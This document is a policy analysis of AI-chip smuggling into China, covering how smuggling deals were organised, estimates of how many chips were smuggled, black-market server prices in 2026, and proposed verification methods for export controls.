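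Harithas divides the movement of smuggled chips into four stages: initial procurement, evasion of customs controls, port exit and transshipment. The deals also needed people to lend their names, put up the money, transfer it to the supplier, satisfy inspectors and keep the hardware running after the sale.

| Task | Jiang (dozens of chips) | William (300 servers) | Hao Global (360 baseboards) | Super Micro case (thousands of servers) |
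|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding supply | Jiang | William | Hsu | Liaw and Chang, inside the server maker |
| Lending a name | some clients' own companies abroad | the client's new Malaysian company | Hao Global | "Company-1"; Shao's companies |
| Preparing papers | Jiang | William, at least in part | Hsu | Chang and executives at "Company-1" |
| Financing | unknown | unknown | customers in China, at least in part | Shao, for some orders |
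| Moving money | unknown | unknown | Fortune Global and accounts in three countries | unknown |
| Freight | Jiang, using shipping companies or a traveller | unknown | a logistics company | a freight firm |
| Passing inspection | none known | William | none known | Chang, Sun and another broker |

Jiang, the Singapore broker behind the student's trip, did most of these tasks himself, and his orders were probably too small to attract a site visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe at least six people or companies, and none of them did everything Jiang did.

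Larger orders bring in more people. A salesman who can get 1,000 servers from a manufacturer may not know a buyer in Shenzhen, and is unlikely to have $300 million to pay for them. In the Aperia case, the companies that allegedly got servers from the makers were separate from the two that took them over.

Large deals don't always require people to divide the work. Mike, the Hong Kong dealer, bought 600 servers through his shell companies, stored them and found the customers. According to Kovar, Greg Lui's company was the buyer in the Earthmade case and Lui arranged at least one of the shipments himself, although much of the money came from shipping companies in Malaysia. Both men handled more hardware than William did.

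Dividing the work also limits what each participant knows. William sometimes did not speak to the final customer at all, and the freight firm in the Super Micro case may not have known that its shipments were illegal. A source in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* describes goods passing through several jurisdictions and front companies to hide their origin. But every extra participant is also a possible witness against the smugglers. EconoTimes reports that Sun's plea agreement requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

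In the Super Micro case, passing inspections became a separate task. EconoTimes reports that the company's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the team was looking at dummies. When the Commerce Department visited in December, Sun allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips implies that the pass-through company had bought roughly 10,000 servers, about five times the August count. Even if all 2,107 had been real, the inspectors would still have needed to locate the rest.

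Brokers were least involved in support after the sale. None of the prosecutions describes a smuggler who maintained the hardware, and buyers had to rely on vendors' guarantees and independent workshops.

Epoch AI notes that all the known diversion cases went through middlemen. It assumes that 57 to 96 per cent of smuggled chips do, with a median of 82 per cent. The true share could be lower, because brokers are easier for journalists to find. They have to look for customers, while a Chinese firm that runs its own front company abroad and uses the servers itself has no reason to advertise.

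### Large orders of servers, small orders of chips

The deals, in the order they became public, suggest a rapid move from single chips to servers. The student's six chips made the news in July 2024, and server deals worth $103 million and $120 million followed a month later. Singapore's prosecutors put their case at $390 million in March 2025, and American prosecutors described purchases of $2.5 billion a year later. Grunewald and Fist describe the same pattern in press reports up to early 2025. The reports from 2023 involved tens of chips at a time, mostly A100s, while later reports involved hundreds or thousands, mostly H100s.

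The move to servers looks much smaller when the deals are listed in the order they happened. English allegedly ordered 750 servers in October 2023, the same autumn that the student flew home with six chips. Li Ming allegedly gave Super Micro a false story a month later, and Earthmade's exports also began in 2023. A newspaper reported the student's trip within a year, while English's order took almost two and a half years to become public. Part of the apparent move to servers is therefore due to the delay in finding out about the server deals.

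The largest totals grew, from English's failed $170 million order to the $2.5 billion that the pass-through company spent, but the second figure is the total of one buyer's purchases over two years. Growth in individual orders is less clear. The 256 servers that Liaw allegedly asked Shao to order in July 2025, for example, were fewer than William had arranged a year earlier.

Servers also account for most of the GPUs listed online. Grunewald and Fist found 57 server listings and 75 card listings in December 2024. If each had the average stock for its type, there would be about 68,000 GPUs in servers, or 70 per cent of the total, and 30,000 sold as cards. The total is close to the 100,000 that Grunewald and Fist infer from the listings.

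That share is only a rough guide. The stock figures came only from the forum Baidu Tieba, and some listings were probably fake. Large sales are unlikely to appear in listings, because buyers get better prices by negotiating with suppliers higher up the supply chain. A single search also cannot show a change over time. The Wall Street Journal had already found complete servers on sale in mid-2024, when it reported the student's trip.

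Smugglers may also bring cards or boards into China to be assembled into servers there. Grunewald and Fist found Chinese retailers advertising machines by Chinese makers such as Inspur with banned Nvidia chips inside, which they take as a sign of this practice.

The shipments found in trade records were small. C4ADS traced 50 shipments through Southeast Asia and India, worth $13.4 million in total. At William's price, that would buy about 34 servers, a ninth of his single order. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), an investigative group, found six shipments of A100s and H100s to two Chinese companies, worth $642,060 in total. Some of these may be among C4ADS's 50, since both groups traced exports through Vietnam.

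Small shipments may contain server boards or complete servers rather than loose cards. A Vietnamese company sent A100s to Hong Kong in lots of eight and 16, enough to fill one and two server boards. C4ADS's average of $268,000 a shipment is close to the price of one H100 server. Sellers also told journalists that they labelled shipments as tea or toys, which a search for GPUs would miss. The $13.4 million figure is therefore a poor measure of the size of the server trade.

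Small purchases are easy to miss too, because Chinese universities often bundle them into large mixed orders, as C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) notes.

Reporters and prosecutors have reason to prefer large cases, so servers probably make up a larger share of the known deals than of the whole trade, but the imbalance is very large. Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions comes to about 157,000 chips. The student, the Shenzhen merchant and the Janford group's completed exports account for 466 loose chips, or 0.3 per cent of the total. Without Super Micro and Megaspeed, which dominate the list, the share is still under 2 per cent, or about 8 per cent if the 1,600 H100s that Epoch AI attributes to ALX Solutions were also loose.

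The difficulty of transport alone does not rule out a large hidden trade in H100 cards. To match the servers on that list, smugglers would have had to move about 157,000 cards unnoticed. Couriers carrying six at a time would need about 26,000 trips, but the cards would fit in about 260 small freight boxes. That assumes each box holds 609 H100s, the figure given in an analysis on the website The Republic of Agora (2024). That many cards weigh more than 600 kg, so moving each box would require a forklift.

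Blackwell chips are better evidence, because Nvidia does not sell the B200 as a loose card. Epoch AI estimates that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s. If so, roughly half or more of the chips smuggled that year travelled on boards or in complete machines. The estimate relies heavily on the big server cases, but the Financial Times also found the B200 widely available from Chinese distributors.

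Servers have probably carried most of the smuggled computing power since at least 2024, but universities and small firms still buy loose chips, a few cards at a time. The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China* describes mid-sized orders of 200 to 300 chips, enough to fill 25 to 38 servers.

### Why large buyers take servers

Chip design explains much of the move to servers in 2025, because the B200 was not available as a loose card. It explains less of the move in 2024, when buyers ordered servers by the hundred even though the H100 was also available as a loose card. Buyers who wanted to train large models had a technical reason to prefer servers, because GPUs on a server board have faster links between them.

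Buyers also turn to servers because Super Micro and Dell sell finished machines, and because a front company that claims to run a cloud business would attract questions if it ordered only parts. But suppliers do sell parts of servers. According to The Wire China, Hao Global's first baseboards from Lenovo cost $180,000 each, when a complete H100 server cost around $300,000. Somebody in China must have supplied the rest of each computer.

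Fixed costs are a good explanation for the size of the orders. Nvidia's rules in the Keelung case required a site visit for any order of eight servers or more. If renting a data centre and staging the servers for such a visit costs $1 million, that adds about $15,600 per chip to an order of eight servers, but only about $400 per chip to an order of 300. Smugglers therefore have an incentive to either stay below the threshold or go far above it.

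However, the same saving would apply to 2,400 loose cards. Fixed costs explain why a buyer wants one large deal instead of many small ones, but not why the buyer would choose servers over chips.

The fourth reason is that buyers want machines that work when they arrive, like the ready-to-use B200 servers that Wu and Olcott describe. An operator who rents out computing power earns nothing from a server that is waiting for parts, a problem that a university adding four cards to a workstation doesn't have.

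Customers who placed large orders in 2024 probably chose complete servers mainly because they wanted working machines and because the links between GPUs were faster. The Hao Global case shows that some customers were still willing to buy boards and finish the computers themselves. From 2025, chip design mattered more.

### The two-ton argument

Jensen Huang's May 2025 remark about the nearly two-ton Grace Blackwell system was part of a broader claim to Bloomberg that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," Fortune reported. He added that customers knew the rules and monitored themselves.

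After prosecutors charged Liaw in March 2026, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks cited the remark in a letter about its possible influence on decisions to license chip sales to China, according to a news report on the website of Banks's office (2026). *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang had dropped the claim by the Senate hearing in December but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

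The original argument holds for couriers, who can't take a two-tonne cabinet through an airport as luggage, but the large deals never depended on luggage. Ports and airlines handle heavy machinery every day, and a two-tonne crate with plausible papers is less unusual than a suitcase full of processors. William's 300 servers weighed about 39 tonnes, as much as 20 such cabinets, and still reached China within weeks.

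Weight adds little to the cost either. Even at $20 a kilogram, flying a two-tonne system to China would cost $40,000. That is just over 1 per cent of the roughly $3.1 million that the Indonesian company Indosat paid for each of its GB200 racks.

Huang was also describing a rack-scale system, while most smugglers sold eight-GPU servers. One rack-scale system weighs as much as 13 to 15 of those servers, so proof that it is hard to move would not have shown that the servers are also hard to move.

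A system's size matters more after delivery, because the largest systems need liquid cooling and skilled installation. The Next Web (2026) reported that in June 2026 Huang repeated Nvidia's argument that smuggled systems suffer without its support. The analysis on The Republic of Agora took nearly the opposite view in 2024, saying that chips need little or no support after a sale. It contrasted them with the most advanced chipmaking machines, which travel in 250 crates and depend heavily on their manufacturer.

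Both views can be right about different hardware, because a single card needs hardly any help, while a liquid-cooled cabinet is closer to the chipmaking machine in how much help it needs.

### Thin evidence for rack-scale systems

The evidence for smuggled eight-GPU servers includes invoices, sales contracts, photographs and a guilty plea. None of the prosecutions in the table names a rack-scale system. The main evidence that such systems were smuggled is still one distributor's unverified claim to have sold ten GB200 racks, although TweakTown's headline, *NVIDIA GB200 AI servers smuggled into China, despite their two-ton weight*, presents the smuggling as fact.

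Even if the claim is true, the quantity is small. Ten racks hold 720 GPUs, the same number as 90 eight-GPU servers, while Gate of the Era and its affiliates probably sold at least 700 servers in a few months. Megaspeed owned both racks and servers, but it is unknown which of them held its missing GPUs.

Chinese companies have also been able to use these systems more easily by renting them abroad. According to Tom's Hardware, the supplier Aivres had found the Chinese customer for Indosat's racks before Indosat bought them. The customer got rack-scale computing without having to move, cool or repair a cabinet in China. The November 2026 rule restricts this kind of arrangement above its computing threshold, which could make smuggled racks more attractive.

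## How large the trade is and what prices show

The known cases are only part of the trade, and nobody has a direct count of the rest, for reasons that Grunewald and Fist explain. An exporter faces criminal penalties only for a wilful violation, so chip companies have little reason to go beyond the minimum checks. BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and it reportedly cannot investigate freely inside China. Independent researchers uncovered large-scale chip smuggling to Russia with the help of Ukrainian soldiers who collected Russian military hardware, but nobody can collect hardware from a Chinese data centre in the same way.

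Researchers estimate the size of the trade either from sellers in China or from hardware that leaves the legitimate supply chain. A smuggled chip normally leaves that supply chain and then reaches one of those sellers, so the two estimates should roughly agree.

### Counting what sellers sell

The resale method multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The two low figures give about 7,800 chips, and the two high figures give 1.8 million.

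For ranges this wide, the usual midpoint is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives 75.5 vendors selling about 1,565 chips each, or roughly 118,000 chips in total. Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for the same year is 140,000. The two figures are close partly because Epoch AI took its ranges from Grunewald and Fist's work, so the match is not independent support.

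The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips per vendor. Many of the sellers in the Wall Street Journal's investigation said they could supply dozens of chips a month. If 75.5 vendors each sold two dozen a month, the total would be about 22,000 a year. The midpoint is more than five times higher because the range also allows for dealers like Mike, who had 4,800 chips in one warehouse.

The estimate also depends on how a simulation treats these large dealers. It can draw one average volume and apply it to every vendor, which gives the 118,000. It can also draw a separate volume for each vendor, so a few very large sellers nearly always appear. If volumes follow a lognormal distribution, with many small sellers and a few huge ones, the average rises to about 2,700 chips per vendor and the total to about 200,000. Epoch AI thinks the first approach gives too wide a range of results and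 the second too narrow a range. Its model is a compromise in which vendors differ from each other but also share good and bad years.

Epoch AI assumes that buyers import about 18 per cent of the chips without a vendor. Including these would raise the count from 118,000 to 144,000 chips, but the same chip can be counted twice when distributors sell to each other.

Grunewald and Fist write that the evidence strongly suggests at least 100,000 chips reached China in 2024. They cite a Chinese start-up founder who thought the country had more than 100,000 H100s, and the online listings imply a similar stock. But their own simulation allows for as few as 10,000, so "at least 100,000" is too strong.

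For 2025, Epoch AI widens the range to 20 to 200 vendors because fewer reports that year included vendor counts. It also allows for much larger sellers, such as Gate of the Era, during the months when the H20 was unavailable. The resale method then gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Counting what leaves the supply chain

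The diversion method starts with alleged cases, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list. If every allegation were true, and journalists and investigators had found a quarter of the trade, the total would be about 1.13 million H100-equivalents (282,000 / 0.25).

Epoch AI's median is less than half of that, because it discounts the allegations before allowing for undetected trade. It counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers as diverted to China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing GPUs. It then assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate. The midpoints of these assumptions account for most of the difference:

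| Step | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Alleged total | 282,000 |
| Super Micro at three-quarters, Megaspeed at half | 191,000 |
| 80 per cent accuracy | 153,000 |
| Divided by a 25 per cent detection rate | 612,000 |
| Epoch AI's published median | 530,000 |

The last gap probably comes from the shapes of the distributions. For example, the model may assign a higher probability to low values for Megaspeed than to high ones.

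Super Micro (about 141,000) and Megaspeed (111,000) together account for 89 per cent of the H100-equivalents on the list. In the calculation above, the total would be about 435,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing GPUs had reached China and 790,000 if all of them had, so an audit of its warehouses could change the estimate substantially.

#### The detection rate

Nobody has measured what share of chip smuggling is detected. Epoch AI bases its 25 per cent estimate partly on studies of other offences, which found detection rates of 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also reveals that person's earlier deals. For example, investigators may later find 20 shipments in one set of messages, all of which customs officers had missed.

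The main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent around that 25 per cent, while a note gives 10 to 60 per cent. Dividing 153,000 by 10 per cent gives 1.53 million, and by 80 per cent gives 191,000. These are close to the ends of the published diversion range, 180,000 to 1.6 million, so uncertainty about detection alone could explain nearly all of the spread in that range.

Using a single detection rate for every case is also questionable. Dividing the Super Micro total by 25 per cent assumes that, for every such operation in the news, the equivalent of three more remain hidden. That seems unlikely for a scheme with thousands of dummy servers, and much more plausible for a front company that buys 20 servers a year. If investigators found half of the trade in the class of the two big cases but only a tenth of the smaller trade, the total would still be about 500,000, but nearly half of it would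 come from small and medium-sized smugglers, who contribute only about a tenth of the alleged total.

The Earthmade case, which prosecutors announced in October 2026, shows that some trade was still hidden when Epoch AI published its estimate that April. If all the servers were like the 27 whose price is known, and each held eight H100s, the case would add about 8,500 chips, or 3 per cent, to the list.

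### The combined estimate and ChinaTalk's figure

Epoch AI combines the two methods to reach a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power, and the top of the range more than half.

The combined median is higher than a weighted average of the two simulations' medians, 530,000 and 700,000. That average would be below 615,000 because the diversion method gets more weight. The model instead averages individual results from the two simulations, and both occasionally produce very large totals, which pull the combined median up.

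Averaging the two estimates also narrows the range, perhaps too much, because the methods share some evidence. William, Mike and three other sellers or couriers appear on both lists. If the press exaggerated their deals, both estimates would be too high.

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates the total at about 452,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 193,500 to 1.35 million. That is about two-thirds of the combined estimate, and most of the difference is in 2025.

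| Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 2024 | 2025 | Through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist, converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | none | none |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | about 660,000 |

ChinaTalk took the median of 140,000 chips for 2024 and treated each chip as an H100. Epoch AI converts the same chips to only 103,000 H100s, because about a third were probably A100s. That correction would lower ChinaTalk's total to 415,000. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a larger share of Blackwell chips, which explains part of the remaining difference.

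News can change these models' estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 until prosecutors announced the Super Micro case. It then rose by 30 per cent, although the number of chips actually smuggled had not changed.

The same analysis estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including roughly a million rented abroad. If that is right, they rented more than twice as much computing power as smugglers delivered. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese AI models need, puts the total at nearly the same number. This gives some support to the total but little to the smuggled portion, because the total could be the same with fewer smuggled chips and more rented computing power.

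### B300 prices in 2026

None of these estimates goes beyond the end of 2025. For 2026, the best public evidence is the prices Chinese buyers pay, and the most widely quoted price is for a server with eight B300s.

| Date | Price in China | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 million yuan ($590,000) | industry sources |
| April 2026 | 5.5 to 7 million yuan ($0.8 million to $1 million) | quotes for immediate delivery |
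| June | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | traders |
| August | 9.06 million yuan ($1.35 million) | order for delivery in 8 to 12 weeks |
| 8 September | 10.3 million yuan ($1.5 million) | contract for delivery in 4 to 8 weeks |
| September | over 15 million yuan ($2.2 million) | quotes for immediate delivery |
| 10 October | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | quotes for immediate delivery |
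| 9 November | $2.8 million | black-market price |
| Late November | up to $3.4 million | highest asking price |
| Early December | $3 million | asking price, with no stock |

Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported the rise to 7 million yuan for Reuters on 30 April. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* includes the start of the Financial Times report that put the price above 8 million, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars* repeats the figure. The prices from August to October come from *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志).

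The later figures come from Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*; Ferreira; and 方 (2026), *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*. The earlier figure of $3.4 million is the top of a range, so the later figure of $3 million does not show that prices fell.

Older hardware also became more expensive. A100 servers rose from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The article converts the higher price to $82,000 in one place and $67,000 in another, so the yuan figures are more reliable. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a restricted Blackwell card for workstations, also rose, from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000.

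#### Quotes and completed sales

A quoted price for a B300 server may be one that nobody has paid. 财经杂志 follows a speculator called Zhou Zijie, who flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that the city had 1,000 of the servers. On his third day he joined 40 or 50 people, all middlemen, outside a hotel where an owner was supposedly staying. Two months later he had not completed a deal. Other newcomers to the trade had run restaurants or beauty salons, sold gold or mined bitcoin. Middlemen can make supply and demand look larger than they are, because 20 of them may be advertising the same server or looking for stock for the same customer.

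Some servers certainly existed, as another broker counted at least four B300 servers and eight H100 servers in three Hong Kong warehouses. A woman who built a data centre in Guizhou province with friends said it had about 64 B300 servers and 512 H200 servers, and that one large internet company rented all of its capacity.

In September, the contract price was 10.3 million yuan while spot quotes were above 15 million, partly because a buyer under contract has to wait and may never get the server. If the seller owed a 30 per cent penalty for selling it to somebody else, the seller would profit by breaking the 10.3 million yuan contract whenever another buyer offered more than 13.4 million. Zhou told 财经杂志 that the servers available for immediate delivery had reached the market through such broken contracts. The contract price therefore understates what it costs to be sure of getting a server.

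Rents suggest that the highest quotes were more than an ordinary operator could earn back. In April a B300 server rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month, according to Pan and colleagues. At that rent, a server bought for 7 million yuan would earn back its price in about 37 months, before electricity and other costs. By October the American rent was $7.72 an hour, presumably per GPU, or about 300,000 yuan a month for a full server in constant use. Even at that higher rent, a server bought for 17 million yuan would take nearly five years to earn back its price. A buyer at that price must have needed the server urgently, expected much higher rents or planned to resell it.

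### Why prices rose

Most of the increase was specific to China. Pan and colleagues report that the American price of a B300 server rose 10 per cent between late 2025 and April 2026, from around $500,000 to $550,000. The Chinese price rose 75 per cent. If it had also risen 10 per cent, it would have reached only 4.4 million yuan. So a worldwide shortage of memory chips, which traders also mentioned, can explain only a small part of the rise.

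The Financial Times gives a lower American price of about $400,000. This makes the markup larger but does not change the comparison over time.

#### Reduced supply

Four industry sources told Pan and colleagues that prices rose sharply after the gray market came under pressure, and they linked the shortage to the March charges against Super Micro's co-founder. Tom's Hardware reported that investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia then disrupted other routes. The timing supports the claim that enforcement reduced supply, though prices had already been rising since early in the year.

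Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States. Data centres in China that year charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, compared with about $10 in America, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*. By mid-2026 Chinese rents matched or exceeded American ones.

#### Rising demand

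Chinese companies also wanted far more computing power. According to Morgan Stanley, an investment bank cited by Pan and colleagues, the Chinese AI developers MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported that usage of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) in February and March was up to six or seven times its December level. That growth in demand could have raised prices sharply even if smugglers had delivered as many servers as before.

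The A100 prices also suggest a general shortage of computing power. A100 servers tripled in price while B300 servers doubled. A crackdown on smuggling should raise prices most for the newest servers, because buyers in China have no older stock of them. However, some A100 buyers probably could no longer afford a B300.

#### China's customs freeze and the November rule

China's customs block on the H200s that Washington had approved cannot be the main reason B300 quotes rose in the autumn of 2026. Quotes roughly doubled between August and October, when Chinese customers received some licensed H200s. Those H200s may have been too few to limit the rise, and most of the first ones had to stay outside the mainland. The block still forced companies that might have bought H200s legally to look elsewhere, and a legal alternative can matter a lot. Gray-market sales fell visibly when the H20 returned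 in July 2025.

The US remote-access rule came too late to explain most of the increase. BIS announced it on 16 November, and the price had already reached $2.8 million a week earlier. Downing reports that Nvidia had by then started limiting Chinese customers' rentals from its overseas partners. After the announcement, B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent, according to 方, while the American rent fell from $7.72 to $7.19. This is consistent with Chinese companies losing access to foreign data centres and trying to rent at home instead.

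The rule may also have created new supply outside China. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers have offered thousands of B300s that were meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. Operators in Asia are trying to rent spare capacity to Americans. If brokers buy some of the unwanted chips for the gray market, the rule could temporarily increase smuggling, even though it makes new purchases harder.

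### What prices can show about enforcement

A widening gap between Chinese and American prices is good evidence that buyers in China cannot get all the hardware they want. In late 2025 a B300 server cost roughly 17 per cent more in China than in the United States. By late November 2026, Ferreira put the Chinese price at five to six times the American price. Even allowing for inflated quotes, restrictions were limiting supply far more than a year earlier. These restrictions include Chinese customs policy as well as American enforcement.

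Prices can rise because fewer servers arrive or because more customers want them, and both probably happened in 2026, so the price gap does not show how many servers reached China. If half as many arrived and each sold for three times as much, smugglers' revenue would rise by 50 per cent.

Higher prices also let dealers lose more servers to seizure and still profit. A dealer who could buy B300 servers at the American price of $550,000 and sell them on delivery for the September contract price would break even with nearly two in three seized, compared with one in three at the B200 prices of 2025. In practice, part of that margin goes to other intermediaries. 财经杂志 found that companies outside China with access to the servers made the large profits, while small brokers like Zhou earned little or nothing.

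A fall in price would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that smugglers had found new routes, or that demand had weakened, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun moving their 2027 hardware budgets to Chinese chips, according to 方. A Shenzhen vendor in Stan's article also sells to Russians and Iranians, so Chinese companies are not the only source of demand. To judge whether enforcement is working, researchers would need to know how many servers were sold as well as what they cost.

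## What the cases imply for controls

Most of the smugglers in these cases faced a check and got past it. William's servers were running when Nvidia's inspectors came, and Hsu had an answer ready for Lenovo's compliance staff. The clearest success came when the supplier's second review of Tommy Shad English's Thai customer stopped a sale of 750 servers.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten methods that BIS, exporters or outside auditors could introduce within about a year. They expect smugglers to get around any single method some of the time, and consider a method worthwhile if it makes evasion expensive enough. The ratings below are theirs, and the last column matches each method to a deal from the earlier sections.

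| Check on the hardware | Effectiveness | Access needed | Deal it might have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing documents | low | not invasive | Hao Global's second order |
| Visiting the site | high | invasive | Super Micro case |
| Video inspection | medium | relatively invasive | William's order, if cameras stayed on |
| Recalling random chips | high | relatively invasive | William's order, after the servers left |
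| Timing a chip's replies | high | not invasive | William's order, after the servers left |

### Checking the hardware

An auditor checks documents by following a random sample of exported chips from the maker to the data centre. The invoice and end-user statement should match the carrier's tracking data and the receiving warehouse's log. Software can do much of the comparison, so the cost is low. Hao Global's second order might have failed such a check, since court papers describe incorrect shipping information on the instalment that agents stopped in Atlanta.

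The servers in the Super Micro case would probably have passed a check of the carrier's records against the invoices, because they did travel to the pass-through company. The illegal part of the journey began afterwards, in unmarked boxes. Avellar and Grunewald think that document checks alone work only against smugglers of low to moderate sophistication.

#### Serial-number records

An inspector also needs to know which chips should be at a site. BIS has export records, but these add up past shipments and do not show what a site holds today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald propose a central registry of serial numbers and owners, which would have to include resales to stay accurate.

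A registry would be especially useful when a smuggled server turns up. If a seller in Shenzhen posts a photograph with a readable serial number, investigators could find the last declared owner and ask where the rest of the order went. Smugglers can remove or swap the labels, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did. But an advanced chip also holds a unique cryptographic key that is much harder to fake than a label and can verify the chip's identity, though only while the server is running.

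#### Inspections

The Super Micro case suggests that inspectors on a site visit should check the credentials of the people they meet against names submitted in advance, because Sun allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant. They should also examine the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

Inspectors do not have to test every server. If a tenth of the servers at a large site were dummies, testing 30 at random would find at least one dummy about 96 per cent of the time. If all 2,107 servers that Super Micro's team counted were dummies, switching on any one of them would have exposed a dummy.

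William's servers were real, so only a second visit could have exposed him. Inspectors making unannounced visits about twice a year would probably have found an empty room within months. By then the servers would have been in China, but the supplier could have refused the next order.

BIS had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each made two visits a week, they could make about 600 a year but would have no time for anything else. These officers also check exports other than AI chips. Private auditors could do more of the work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them. The allegedly "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case is a good reason for BIS to assign auditors instead of letting companies choose their own.

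Inspectors can also concentrate too much on declared sites. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on such inspections in the 1980s, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. Confirming that 300 servers are at their declared address does not show whether another 300 are in an undeclared warehouse.

Inspecting servers by video saves the cost of travel. Fixed cameras in Johor Bahru could have shown workers taking William's servers away. In a live walkthrough, an auditor tells staff which rack to open or asks them to hold up a code, which makes it harder to use an old recording. A smuggler could still substitute AI-generated video, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest cameras that sign their footage cryptographically and film one another.

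#### Recalling random chips

BIS could instead pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A few requests can reveal that many chips are missing. Nvidia did not find 37 per cent of Megaspeed's imports. If the same share of a company's chips were missing, five random requests would have a 90 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip.

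Data centres already replace some of their chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. BIS could lend owners a spare while it examined the original. Secure storage and trained staff at each embassy would cost more than the spares.

The weakness is that a single chip is easy to move. The student in the first case carried six on one flight from Singapore to China, and a courier could bring one back just as easily within 48 hours. Requiring the owner to ship the chip through a carrier such as FedEx helps a little, but the courier could still fly it back and then give it to the carrier. A request for 50 chips at once would be much harder to evade, particularly if they came from servers in use.

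### Location verification by delay

Location verification tests whether a running chip is near a particular place. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known address, sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most five of them travelling in each direction, so the chip is within about 1,000 km. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 km per millisecond, and some radio links come close to that speed. A cautious verifier would therefore use 1,500 km, since no signal can travel faster:

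maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × signal speed

The true distance is usually much shorter, because cables do not run in straight lines, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign its answer. A smuggler can make the chip look farther away by adding more delay, but cannot make a reply arrive sooner than light could have carried it.

Checking a chip's location by timing its replies works well for Malaysia. Hainan, in China's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so even at light speed in a vacuum a reply from there would take about 13 milliseconds. A server in Johor Bahru, just across the strait from Singapore, could answer in a small fraction of that time. Taiwan is harder because the Chinese coast is less than 200 km from Taipei. A chip in Taipei would have to reply in little more than a millisecond to rule out that coast, and signing the reply could take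 longer than that. The landmark could measure the signing time separately, but a verifier could safely subtract it only if a smuggler could not speed up the signing.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also shorten the measured delay by using private fibre and faster connections. This could fool a verifier who relied on typical internet speeds, although it does not break the physical limit. Suppose replies from Shenzhen normally reached Singapore after 40 milliseconds, and the verifier accepted anything under 30 as local. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a direct fibre could return a reply in roughly 26 milliseconds and pass. A limit of 13 milliseconds would exclude Shenzhen even over a direct fibre.

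The method fails completely if somebody copies the chip's secret key, because a computer in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in China. It also fails if a smuggler controls the landmark. A chip cannot answer while it is in a crate or switched off. Replies could have shown that William's servers were in Johor Bahru on inspection day, but afterwards the replies would have stopped or arrived too slowly. A useful rule would treat missing or slow replies as a reason to investigate, and set a deadline for each new chip's first report. Without the deadline, the pass-through company in the Super Micro case could have kept saying that its servers were in storage.

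Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chips' internal software would cost under $1 million and that the landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the highest asking prices of November 2026, $12.5 million would buy fewer than four smuggled B300 servers.

### Resellers and freight firms

Nvidia and the server makers are generally not liable once a distributor resells their products, unless they know of a planned diversion. The reseller is liable, but enforcing this abroad is difficult because investigators may need company records that only a foreign government can obtain.

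If resales required a licence, an official could review a deal before the hardware moved. The November 2026 rule now allows this review for most buyers when chips are exported to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. William's order and the shipments to Aperia would have needed licences under that rule. The rule also delays honest buyers in those countries and gives BIS more applications to process.

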